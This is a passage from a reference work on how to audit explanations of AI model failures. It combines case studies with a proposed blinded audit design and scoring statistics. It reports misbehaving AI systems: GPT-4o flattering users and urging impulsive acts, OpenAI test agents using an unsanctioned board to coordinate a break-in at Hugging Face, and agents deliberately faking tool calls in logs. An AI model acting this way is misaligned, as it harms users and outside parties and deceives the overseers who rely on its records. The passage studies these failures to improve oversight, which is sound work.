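The Russian replies mentioned earlier came from versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that were still in training at Anthropic. In one example, a distressed user wrote in English at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the word was not necessary. The output of their natural language autoencoder also mentioned Russian at points in the message before "vodka". According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the word "next", which also came before "vodka".

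The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The autoencoder's texts mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool was not naming languages at random. But all five conversations ended in a switch. If the model also represents many other users as Russian speakers and then answers them in English, the representation is not enough to explain the failure. Testing this would require similar messages that received an English reply.

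The references to a language appeared so early and persistently that the team suspected the fine-tuning data contained half-translated examples, and they later found some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the examples "corroborated" their hypothesis, while Anthropic's summary for general readers says the data "caused" the behaviour. The published evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

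The discovery is more persuasive because the prediction was specific. But a large training set contains many kinds of error, so someone who searches for one kind has a good chance of finding a few examples. The case study omits the number of malformed pairs, whether they covered all five languages, and whether the switching stopped once Anthropic removed them. The autoencoder's contribution is also uncertain, since older models could often guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour.

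Another failure of Opus 4.6 can be linked more precisely to its training data. Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes calculated one answer to a maths problem but repeatedly wrote another. They called this "answer thrashing". In one case, the model worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres, wrote 48, noted the mistake and wrote 48 again. In its reasoning, it eventually suggested that a demon had possessed it. The answer key used in training was wrong for this problem, and the model had received higher rewards for answering 48.

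Here the faulty data predict the exact number the model wrote. The match could be a coincidence, because 48 is twice 24, and the model and whoever wrote the answer key could each have forgotten to halve something. Evidence from inside the model makes this less likely. Circuit tracing linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. The output of a tool that turns activations into text, applied to a token in the same statement, described 48 as the standard answer.

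Researchers could test the explanation by changing the triangle's measurements. If the model has memorised an answer to this problem, a sufficiently different problem should not make it write 48. They could also correct the answer key and repeat the training. The system card reports neither test. It states that thrashing "often" occurred on problems with wrong answer keys, but not how often it occurred on problems with correct ones. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use, so the case concerns a model in training more than a released product.

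The system card also describes an explanation that the researchers abandoned. They asked the model to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as the tool's result. Features related to deception were active, so the team investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. Circuit tracing suggested instead that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer more than on the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so they could not have caused that answer.

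This correction shows why it matters where in a transcript a feature becomes active. But both explanations came from interpretability methods, and no independent finding established which was right, so the case cannot be used to test those methods against a known cause.

### Server and compiler faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Some people who wrote in English received replies with stray Thai characters. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the serving system. The Thai characters resemble the Russian replies, and someone could have wrongly explained them in a similar way, by supposing that the model had learned to mix languages from its training text.

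The complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of high demand. The faults overlapped in time and affected different models. This table combines details from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) with dates from the company's incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

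| Fault | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September; 16% of requests in the worst hour |
| Server misconfiguration | An error during token generation produced tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
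| Compiler bug | The software that selects likely tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The compiler bug shows that a model can fail even when its own computation is correct. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software then chooses from the most likely ones. Anthropic's software found these with a fast approximate method. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had a hidden bug that sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens. As a result, the software could leave out the right word even when the model had ranked it first.

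An activation-reading tool could have misled investigators about the cause of the Thai characters. Before the first stray character, the activations would probably have contained nothing about Thai. After it, the character was part of the model's input, so features for Thai could have become active and looked like a cause. A better test is to run the same model and prompt on different hardware. Anthropic served Claude on three kinds of chip, and a fault in the model's weights should have appeared on all of them.

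Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the changes behind the other two faults. It also published code demonstrating the compiler bug. Mike Hearn, a reader quoted by InfoQ, criticised the code as closer to a reproduction of the bug than a proper automated test, but a reproduction is what matters for establishing the cause. The bug was inconsistent, and Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, though it rolled back the change there too as a precaution. The evidence that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affected Sonnet 4.

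The fixes that could have helped Sonnet 4 all arrived between 2 and 5 September, so a drop in general complaints about that model would not have shown which fix had worked. A distinctive symptom, such as Thai characters, is easier to match to one fault.

On 9 September, Anthropic listed two bugs as resolved in its incident log and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Its postmortem eight days later described three bugs, so an explanation that covered only the first two would have been correct but incomplete.

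Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic* (2025), quotes the company's explanation of why diagnosis was slow. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's evaluations did not show the decline that users noticed. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find and reproduce the failures. Detailed reports from users helped isolate the bugs.

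### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

An early statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said in general terms that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's "early assessment" was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been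 holding sycophancy in check. The new reward is a plausible cause because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The rollback is strong evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it cannot show which change was responsible because it reversed all of them at once. OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial individually, but this doesn't establish that only the combination was harmful. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, so one change could have made the model sycophantic by itself without anyone measuring it.

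Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to detecting the sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI suspects of encouraging it.

Retraining could separate the effects of the three changes. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. If nothing else changed, OpenAI would already have two of these models, the old version and the update, and could train the other six. Testing existing models might cost less. OpenAI often tests adjustments to training separately before combining them, so if it had kept those models, it could have measured their sycophancy without training anything new. OpenAI's account includes neither comparison. It says that the model's stored memories of users made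 sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Strength of the evidence

The table grades the main causal claims by the best evidence that the companies published.

| Claim | Best published evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler bug made Haiku 3.5 lose likely tokens | Code that demonstrates the bug, and a rollback | Reproduction and reversal |
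| A server misconfiguration put Thai characters into replies | Rollback | Reversal |
| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic | Return to the previous version | Reversal |
| The Nerdy prompt brought out goblins in GPT-5.4 | Fewer mentions after OpenAI retired the personality | Reversal |
| A wrong answer key taught Opus 4.6 to write 48 | The answer key, with support from the model's internals | Data inspection |
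| Malformed translations taught Opus 4.6 to switch languages | Matching examples in the training data | Data inspection |
| The Nerdy reward taught GPT models to mention goblins | Higher scores for creature words, and parallel rises during training | Correlation |
| The thumbs-up reward contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy | A plausible mechanism | Untested |

The best-supported explanations involve things that engineers can undo quickly, such as a server setting, a system prompt or a release. Undoing part of a model's training takes far more work, so explanations that attribute a failure to training tend to have weaker support even when they are correct. A collection limited to cases where engineers confirmed the cause by undoing it would therefore contain many serving faults and few failures that a model had learned.

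Companies also choose which investigations to publish. Anthropic, in a passage Willison quotes, says it does not typically share this level of technical detail about its infrastructure. An investigation that finds no clear cause makes a less satisfying report, so the published cases probably over-represent failures that were easy to trace. Outsiders do not know how many investigations found nothing or settled on the wrong cause, so they cannot calculate an error rate from the published successes.

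Companies usually investigate their own models' failures and may prefer some explanations to others. For example, a server fault is less damaging to a company's reputation than a deliberate reduction in quality. Anthropic's explanation is well supported, but outsiders cannot inspect its servers to see whether anything else contributed.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic attributed this to three changes to the product, which it has since reversed or fixed: a change to the default amount of reasoning, a caching bug, and an instruction to be less wordy that it added on 16 April and withdrew four days later. At first, Anthropic had not reproduced the problems users reported, either through its staff's own use or in its evaluations. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions of the software, that the caching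 bug affected only sessions in a particular state, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the prompt.

A user, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not verify everything in her report, but InfoQ considers the symptoms she described a close match. People outside Anthropic can use session files to establish that a model's behaviour changed and when. To connect the change to a particular setting or line of a prompt, Laurenzo would have needed a record of Anthropic's changes and a way to switch each one off.

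## Choosing the cases, the reference standard and the blinding for an audit

To measure how often explanations of AI failures are right, an auditor needs failures selected without regard to whether they had been solved, and explanations written before anyone knew the cause. Published incident reports rarely supply either. The audit design below is this reference's own proposal for getting both, and its numbers are untested starting points. The design involves five groups and consists mostly of ways to keep them separate.

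| Group | Task | What it must not know while working |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Records failures, draws cases, commissions planted ones and keeps the sealed files | Nothing is hidden, so the registrar neither explains nor grades |
| Interpretability team | Explains each failure with white-box tools | The cause, and whether anyone planted it |
| Comparison team | Explains the same failures from transcripts and by questioning the model | The same, and all output from the tools |
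| Reference team | Establishes the cause by experiment | Both teams' explanations, and whether anyone planted the cause |
| Reviewers | Decide whether explanation and cause match | Which team wrote the explanation, and how confident it was |

### Registering failures and drawing cases

The registrar first defines in writing what counts as a failure. As soon as someone reports a failure that fits the definition, the registrar enters it in a register with the prompt, the output and a plain description of what went wrong. The description has to be written this early because a person who already knows the cause may include details that point to it. The guessing test that Karvonen and colleagues gave to older models may have this weakness.

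The registrar also saves the system that failed, including the model's weights, the server settings, the standing instructions and any copies from earlier in training. Without these, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

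Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. The register should therefore cover failures in internal use as well as those customers report.

The registrar then takes either every failure in a fixed period or a random sample. AHRQ likewise accepted only consecutive or randomly sampled cases in its autopsy review. A company will also want to investigate its worst failures, even if the sample misses them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The registrar can do both by taking, for example, every severe failure and a random tenth of the rest, because an analyst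 who knows these fractions can weight the results.

The choice of records within a case needs the same care. OpenAI at first gave METR's researchers about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers could not use this set to estimate what share of the agents on the message board had joined the attack. After they noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the board.

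One serving fault can produce thousands of complaints, which would dominate a random sample. The registrar can instead group complaints that share a symptom and a period, then sample the groups. Some groups will mix several causes, as the complaints about Claude did in August 2025, and the reference team should then report each cause. Failures that nobody complains about would be missing from the register, so staff should also read a random sample of ordinary outputs each week and register the failures they find.

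### Fixing the question

For each case, the registrar writes a question that specifies the behaviour, how to measure it and the level of cause to look for. In the calendar example, the question might be "In requests like this one, what about the serving system makes the assistant enter the wrong month?" A yes-or-no check on each response gives a failure rate that every later experiment can use.

Asking about only one level can give away the answer, because a team asked only about the serving system will guess that the fault lies there. The registrar should ask about the input, the training and the serving system in every case, and accept "nothing at this level" as an answer. Each answer gets its own verdict, so a team that correctly reports an ambiguous date in the input keeps credit for that answer even if the training data also contributed.

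Whoever writes the question should also state how specific an answer must be. "Something in the training data" is almost always true, so the answer should be specific enough that it could be wrong, such as "training examples with an English prompt and a Russian response." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify an AI developer's specific safety claims.

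### Sealing the explanations

The interpretability team and the comparison team receive the same case file and the same amount of time. Each team then seals an answer to every question. For the calendar failure, the answer about the serving system might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Leading explanation | The product does not pass the user's locale to the model (65%) |
| Ranked alternatives | The standing instructions contain a sample date in American order (20%); something else, or nothing at this level (15%) |
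| Predicted effect of a fix | Passing on the locale lowers the error rate from 60% to between 5% and 20% |
| Result that would refute the explanation | The error rate stays above 50% with the locale passed on |
| Where the idea came from | The transcript, the model's own answers or a named tool |

The probabilities must add up to 100%, including a share for causes the team has not thought of. The team seals the file by publishing a dated cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. If the file is released, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the explanation.

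An engineer can check the predicted effect by applying the fix, without judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The prediction doesn't replace the explanation, because a fix can work for the wrong reason.

An interpretability team can edit the prompt, see the failure disappear and only then write down the cause, whereas a physician records a diagnosis before the autopsy. If the reference team repeats the same edit, its agreement shows only that the experiment is repeatable. Karvonen and colleagues' read-only rule avoids this problem but would exclude methods that investigators use in practice.

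The audit can cover both situations by asking the interpretability team for two sealed files. The team writes the first after reading only the transcript and activations, and the second after running any experiments it likes. The reference team must test the second file with an intervention that the interpretability team did not use, such as retraining or editing a different set of prompts. The registrar checks the interpretability team's experiment log to confirm that it did not use that intervention.

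### Reference standards for each level of cause

The reference team investigates without seeing the sealed files. The table ranks six reference standards by how firmly a positive result establishes a cause.

| Rank | Reference standard | Level of cause it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted cause | Whichever level the builders altered | Natural failures may be harder or easier to explain |
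| 2 | Reproduction and reversal of a fault | Serving system, including standing instructions | Undoing several changes at once does not show which one mattered |
| 3 | Prompt edits | Input | One edit can change several things |
| 4 | Retraining | Training data and rewards | Other data can teach the same behaviour, and runs differ by chance |
| 5 | Data inspection | None alone; supports claims about training | Suspicious examples may have had no effect |
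| 6 | Expert panel | None alone; gives a provisional answer at any level | Members may share a mistaken belief |

Prompt edits rank above retraining because they leave the model unchanged and are easy enough to repeat many times. But the ranking matters only when two standards address the same level. For a claim about training data, even a small retraining experiment is more informative than any number of prompt edits.

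None of the six can show whether a claim about a model's internals is true, except in small networks with weights set by hand. Activation patching comes closest, but if the investigators use the tool under test to choose what to patch, the tool's errors can carry over into the check. The audit should therefore score a claim about internals by testing the team's predictions about behaviour. For example, a team that says the model represents a user as a Russian speaker should also predict which new English messages will receive Russian replies.

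The reference team gives each candidate cause one of three verdicts:

- **Established:** adding the suspected cause produces the failure, or removing it prevents the failure, by a margin that the team set in advance.
- **Refuted:** precise experiments find that neither adding nor removing it has a meaningful effect.
- **Undetermined:** the evidence supports neither of the other verdicts.

Data inspection or an expert panel alone can justify a verdict of "undetermined" at most. Under these rules, the compiler bug that made Claude Haiku 3.5 drop likely tokens counts as an established cause, while OpenAI's claim that the Nerdy reward taught its models to mention goblins is undetermined.

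An audit must keep undetermined cases in its published results. Martins and colleagues excluded inconclusive autopsies from their study of patients with HIV, but an audit that did the same would describe only failures that are easy to trace. Each case should have a fixed budget, and if the money runs out before the cause is found, the verdict should be "undetermined". Because the registrar has saved the failed system, someone can reopen the case later.

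The reference team might find one component cause and never test another that the interpretability team correctly identified, so a true explanation could be counted as wrong. To make this less likely, the reference team first seals its own finding. The registrar then collects the candidate causes from all three teams, removes the teams' names, adds a few plausible causes that nobody proposed, and sends the list to the reference team, which tests every item to the same standard.

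### Comparing the explanation with the cause

Two reviewers independently read each explanation beside the reference team's results. They decide whether it identifies an established cause, only part of one or something else, or is too vague to judge. A third reviewer, who sees both gradings without the reviewers' names, settles disagreements. This should be a new person, unlike in the study by Martins and colleagues, where the senior pathologist who settled disagreements was also one of the original two reviewers.

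Reviewers should grade written explanations rather than a tool's raw output, because scoring the output directly can overstate how much the tool helps an investigator, as it did in AuditBench. Szablewski and colleagues graded written explanations for activation oracles and steering. A language model that did not know the audited model's quirk wrote a hypothesis from the tool's output, and a separate judge that knew the quirk graded it. For the logit lens and a related method, they scored the tokens directly against the quirk.

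### Mixing planted and natural cases

An audit of 100 cases might include 60 natural failures, 25 planted ones and 15 with a false lead. To create a false lead, builders take a model that already fails for another reason and add a conspicuous flaw, such as a batch of badly translated training examples. They then retrain the model to confirm that the flaw does not contribute to the failure. These cases show how often a team blames something merely because it looks suspicious.

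The teams should receive every case in the same format. They should also access every model through the same interface, so that they cannot compare weights between cases to see which copies had extra training.

The builders need to use several training methods, because a method that leaves obvious traces would make the tools look better than they are. They also need to know whether a planted cause is obvious without any tool. Szablewski and colleagues left one group of submarine models out of their main results because an investigator could often infer something about the quirk from ordinary samples of the models' output. An audit can keep such cases, because the comparison team's success will show how easy they were.

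The planted cases also test the reference team. The team does not know which cases are planted, so the share of planted causes it finds indicates how often its experiments miss a cause. Pathologists cannot check autopsies this way, because nobody can plant a disease in a patient. The check covers only the kinds of cause that builders know how to plant, so the team may miss natural causes more often than planted ones.

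### Where the medical comparison fails

Some differences between patients and models make an AI audit stronger than an autopsy study. A reviewer who assigns a case to Goldman's class I has to guess what treatment would have achieved, but an engineer can apply a fix to a copy of the model and count the remaining failures. Several teams can also investigate identical copies independently, whereas a pathologist's examination alters the body for later examiners.

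The audit is also harder because an AI failure may have more than one cause. A pathologist often finds a single lesion, such as a clot in the lungs, that accounts for the death, but an AI failure may have ten redundant sources in the training data, or depend on two parameter names that cause trouble only together. The answer key therefore has to list several conditions and the measured effect of each.

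AI agents can also tamper with the evidence about their own behaviour. METR estimates that agents deliberately faked tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts it studied. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The registrar should keep logs where the model under investigation cannot alter them.

METR's researchers also depended on AI to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. A reference team that needs AI help should use a different model from the one under investigation, preferably from another developer.

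An audit finding can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its software, whereas an autopsy finding remains true of the patient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A tool's success rate should likewise apply only to the models and kinds of failure in the audit.

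Hospitals also separate the two roles better than AI companies do. The physician and the pathologist are different people with different jobs, even if they work for the same hospital, whereas an AI developer often trains the model, explains its failure, investigates the cause and decides what to publish.

### Independence, confidentiality and cost

Only the developer can change its servers or repeat its full training, so outsiders cannot run the whole audit alone. They should at least draw the cases, keep the sealed files and review the results. These tasks need far less confidential access than retraining, and giving them to outsiders prevents the developer from choosing favourable cases or rewriting explanations. The developer's engineers can then join the reference team, provided they did not build the tool under test or train the model that failed.

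OpenAI kept much more control over METR's investigation. The parties agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR's researchers planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They did not investigate whether training agents to collaborate had contributed to the attack, because this was outside the agreed scope.

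METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that its researchers worried a critical account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The researchers stand by their conclusions. An auditor who depends on voluntary invitations will face the same pressure even without a fee.

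A register limited to events that developers must currently report by law would miss some serious failures. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

In autumn 2026, developers began to give independent evaluators longer and deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

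OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

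Auditors need independence as well as access. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, and that payment not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. An audit of explanations should also bar anyone with a stake in a particular tool from the reference team and the review.

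Confidentiality is harder to settle, because the cause of a failure may be a trade secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One source said information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A workable rule would let the developer redact the details of a cause, but require it to disclose the number of cases, the verdicts and that a redaction was made. Otherwise, the developer could hide the cases in which its explanations were wrong.

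How much access auditors need depends on their task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and their access to a model's internals. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the internals. That access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly returned the model's response to a different input. A reference team that edits prompts may therefore need many queries and little internal access, but an outsider checking that the developer has supplied the model's real responses may need access to its internals.

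The cost of the audit will depend mostly on how many cases require retraining. Prompt-edit investigations are cheap enough to run for every case, and Karvonen and colleagues found that an open model could complete successful investigations for less than a tenth of the usual price. The reference team should reserve retraining for a random subset of cases, which the registrar draws before anyone opens the sealed files. If the team instead retrained only where an explanation looked doubtful, it would rarely apply retraining, the strongest test, to explanations that were confident but wrong about the training data.

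## Scoring and analysing an audit

An audit needs to grade how serious each error was, as well as report the share of explanations that the reviewers matched to an established cause. A wrong date in an otherwise correct account lowers that share as much as a wrong cause that leads engineers to retrain a model unnecessarily.

### Classes of error

The scheme below adapts Goldman's classes, but the criterion is whether the proposed fix works instead of whether treatment could have prolonged life. All the examples are about the calendar assistant that enters the wrong month.

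| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wrong cause, and the fix fails | The team blames a sample date in the standing instructions. Engineers delete it and the error continues, because the product was not passing on the user's locale |
| II | Wrong cause, but the fix works | The team thinks the slash in "03/04" garbles the input. Writing the month as a word removes the error, but only because the date is no longer ambiguous |
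| III | Real cause, but a contributing cause missed | The team finds one website that taught the model American dates and misses a second |
| IV | Right cause, with a minor error that does not affect the fix | The team correctly reports the missing locale but names the wrong software release as its origin |
| V | Agreement | The team reports the missing locale, and passing it on prevents the error |
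| VI | Undetermined | The reference team spends its budget without establishing a cause |

As in the autopsy studies, each explanation goes into the most serious class that applies. A Class II explanation still counts as an error because naming the wrong cause can lead to a bad fix later. An engineer who blames the slash might replace it with a hyphen elsewhere, and the failure would return.

In Class III, fixing the cause that the team found may prevent most of the failures, or almost none if the missed cause can produce them alone, as the second website might. The audit should therefore report how much of the failure remains after each fix.

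Vague explanations belong in class I because they lead to no fix. Class VI depends only on the reference team. Otherwise, an interpretability team could lower its error rate by refusing to commit to a specific explanation.

A match rate alone can hide a real improvement. In the Berlin autopsies that Wittschieber and colleagues graded, class I errors, in which doctors missed a fatal disease they could have treated, fell sharply between 1988 and 2008. Class III errors rose by nearly as much, so the two classes together went only from 39.5% of cases to 37.7%, and counting only matches would have shown little progress.

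### Credit for ranked guesses

An investigator who submits ten guesses is doing much the same as a doctor who lists a patient's possible diseases, with the most likely first. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supported that many. A 58% success rate with ten guesses is a much weaker result than 58% with one.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, show how much the scoring rule matters. They gave the AI system CaBot referral letters for 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases. Its first choice was right in 35 cases (48.6%), it mentioned the right disease or gene somewhere in its answer in 46 (63.9%), and it named the right broad category in 50 (69.4%). The abstract gives only the last figure, as the share of cases in which CaBot identified the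 "working diagnosis".

An audit should report how often the first guess is correct as its main result, along with how often the known cause appears in the top three guesses and in the full list. Giving credit for lower-ranked guesses makes most sense when they are easy to check. An engineer can test ten prompt edits in an afternoon, but ten guesses about training data could require ten sets of retraining runs.

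Longer lists are also more likely to be right by luck. With N possible causes, a random list of k guesses includes the right one k/N of the time. Murray and colleagues extend their chance correction to such lists:

corrected score = (C − k/N) / (1 − k/N),

where C is the share of cases in which the list includes the true cause. If there are 20 possible causes and C is 60%, the score is 0.58 for one guess, 0.53 for three and only 0.20 for ten.

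Written explanations are not chosen from a fixed list, so N is usually unknown. The registrar can estimate how often explanations match by chance by having reviewers grade some of them against the cause of a different failure with similar symptoms. If reviewers accept 12% of these mismatched pairs as matches, 0.12 replaces k/N in the formula.

### Stated confidence

The teams also record a probability for each explanation in their sealed files. Karvonen and colleagues collected probabilities from their agents too, but scored only accuracy and AUROC. AUROC depends only on how an agent ranks the claims, so it would stay the same if the agent halved every probability.

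A team is calibrated if its explanations are right as often as it says they will be, for example in 70% of the cases where it states 70%. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the explanation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. These invented results cover 300 explanations:

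| Stated confidence | Explanations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| 50% | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| All | 300 | 198 | 66% |

The team is overconfident, especially when it says 90%. Its Brier score is 0.210, only slightly better than the 0.224 it would get by stating 66% every time. Correcting its overconfidence would not help much, because stating the true share of correct explanations for each group would only have improved the score to 0.205. Its bigger weakness is that it cannot tell its right explanations from its wrong ones very well.

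Auditors should also count the class I errors at each level of confidence. Errors in the 90% group are the most dangerous because engineers are least likely to test those explanations before acting on them.

### Comparing two investigators

Suppose an investigator with an interpretability tool produced these 300 explanations, and a baseline investigator explained the same failures without the tool. If only class V counts as right, the baseline investigator was right on 180 failures (60%) and the tool-assisted investigator on 198 (66%).

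| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 168 | 30 | 198 |
| Wrong with the tool | 12 | 90 | 102 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 cases in which one investigator was right and the other wrong. If the tool made no difference, about 21 of these should favour each side. The statistic is

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 = 7.7.

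Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 0.5% of the time, so the six-point gain is probably real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10 points.

Giving both investigators the same failures makes the test much more sensitive. If they had worked on separate sets of 300 failures and their success rates had been unchanged, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.13).

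The test cannot show that the tool caused the gain, because if the two investigators are different people, one may be better at the job. An auditor can address this by having them swap roles for a random half of the failures. With AI agents, the auditor can run the same agent with and without the tool.

The error classes might also change the verdict:

| Class | Baseline | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
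| I | 66 | 69 |
| II | 12 | 9 |
| III | 30 | 18 |
| IV | 12 | 6 |
| V | 180 | 198 |

Here the tool-assisted investigator gave more complete and precise explanations, but engineers following its advice would have applied slightly more fixes that failed. A developer who mainly wants to avoid failed fixes would have little reason to adopt the tool.

The auditor should also check whether the gain came from natural or planted failures. If most of the 18 extra successes were on planted failures, the tool may only have detected traces of the planting.

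Undetermined cases add further uncertainty. If the audit began with 340 failures and the reference team could not determine the cause of 40, the tool-assisted investigator's accuracy on all 340 could be from 58% to 70%.

### How many cases an audit needs

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

randomly drawn cases. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of five points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. The requirement applies separately to every group whose rate the audit reports. If natural failures make up 60% of the cases, the audit needs 410 in total to estimate their error rate this precisely. An audit of 100 cases with 60 natural failures would have a margin of about ten points.

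Comparing two investigators requires a different sample-size calculation. If they differ on 14% of cases, as in the example, about 300 shared cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of six percentage points.

For more complicated designs, auditors can simulate the study before running it. Wittschieber and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of results for each sample size they considered and counted how often their test detected the change they had built in. They found that distinguishing a discrepancy rate of 55% from one of 45% would take 407 patients in each of two separate groups.

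### Selective checking and mistaken reference findings

The reference team may not be able to carry out 300 investigations. Suppose the two investigators gave the same explanation in 198 cases, of which 168 were right and 30 wrong, and different explanations in the other 102. If the reference team checked only the disagreements, it would still find the 30 cases where only the tool-assisted investigator was right and the 12 where only the baseline investigator was right, so McNemar's statistic would not change. But the tool-assisted investigator would appear to be right in only 30 of 102 cases, or 29%.

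Checking a random third of the agreements as well would solve the problem. Among those 66 cases, the team would expect to find 56 right explanations. Counting each of those 56 three times and adding the 30 gives 198 of 300, the correct total. This takes 168 investigations instead of 300.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends similar random checks for AI judges. Auditors do not need to know what kinds of mistakes a judge makes, but every case must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

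Mistakes by the reference team have little effect on the measured gain if they are unrelated to the tool. If 5% of the "established" causes were wrong at random, and neither investigator happened to name the same wrong cause as the reference team, each would lose about 5% of its successes, and the gain would shrink from 18 cases to about 17.

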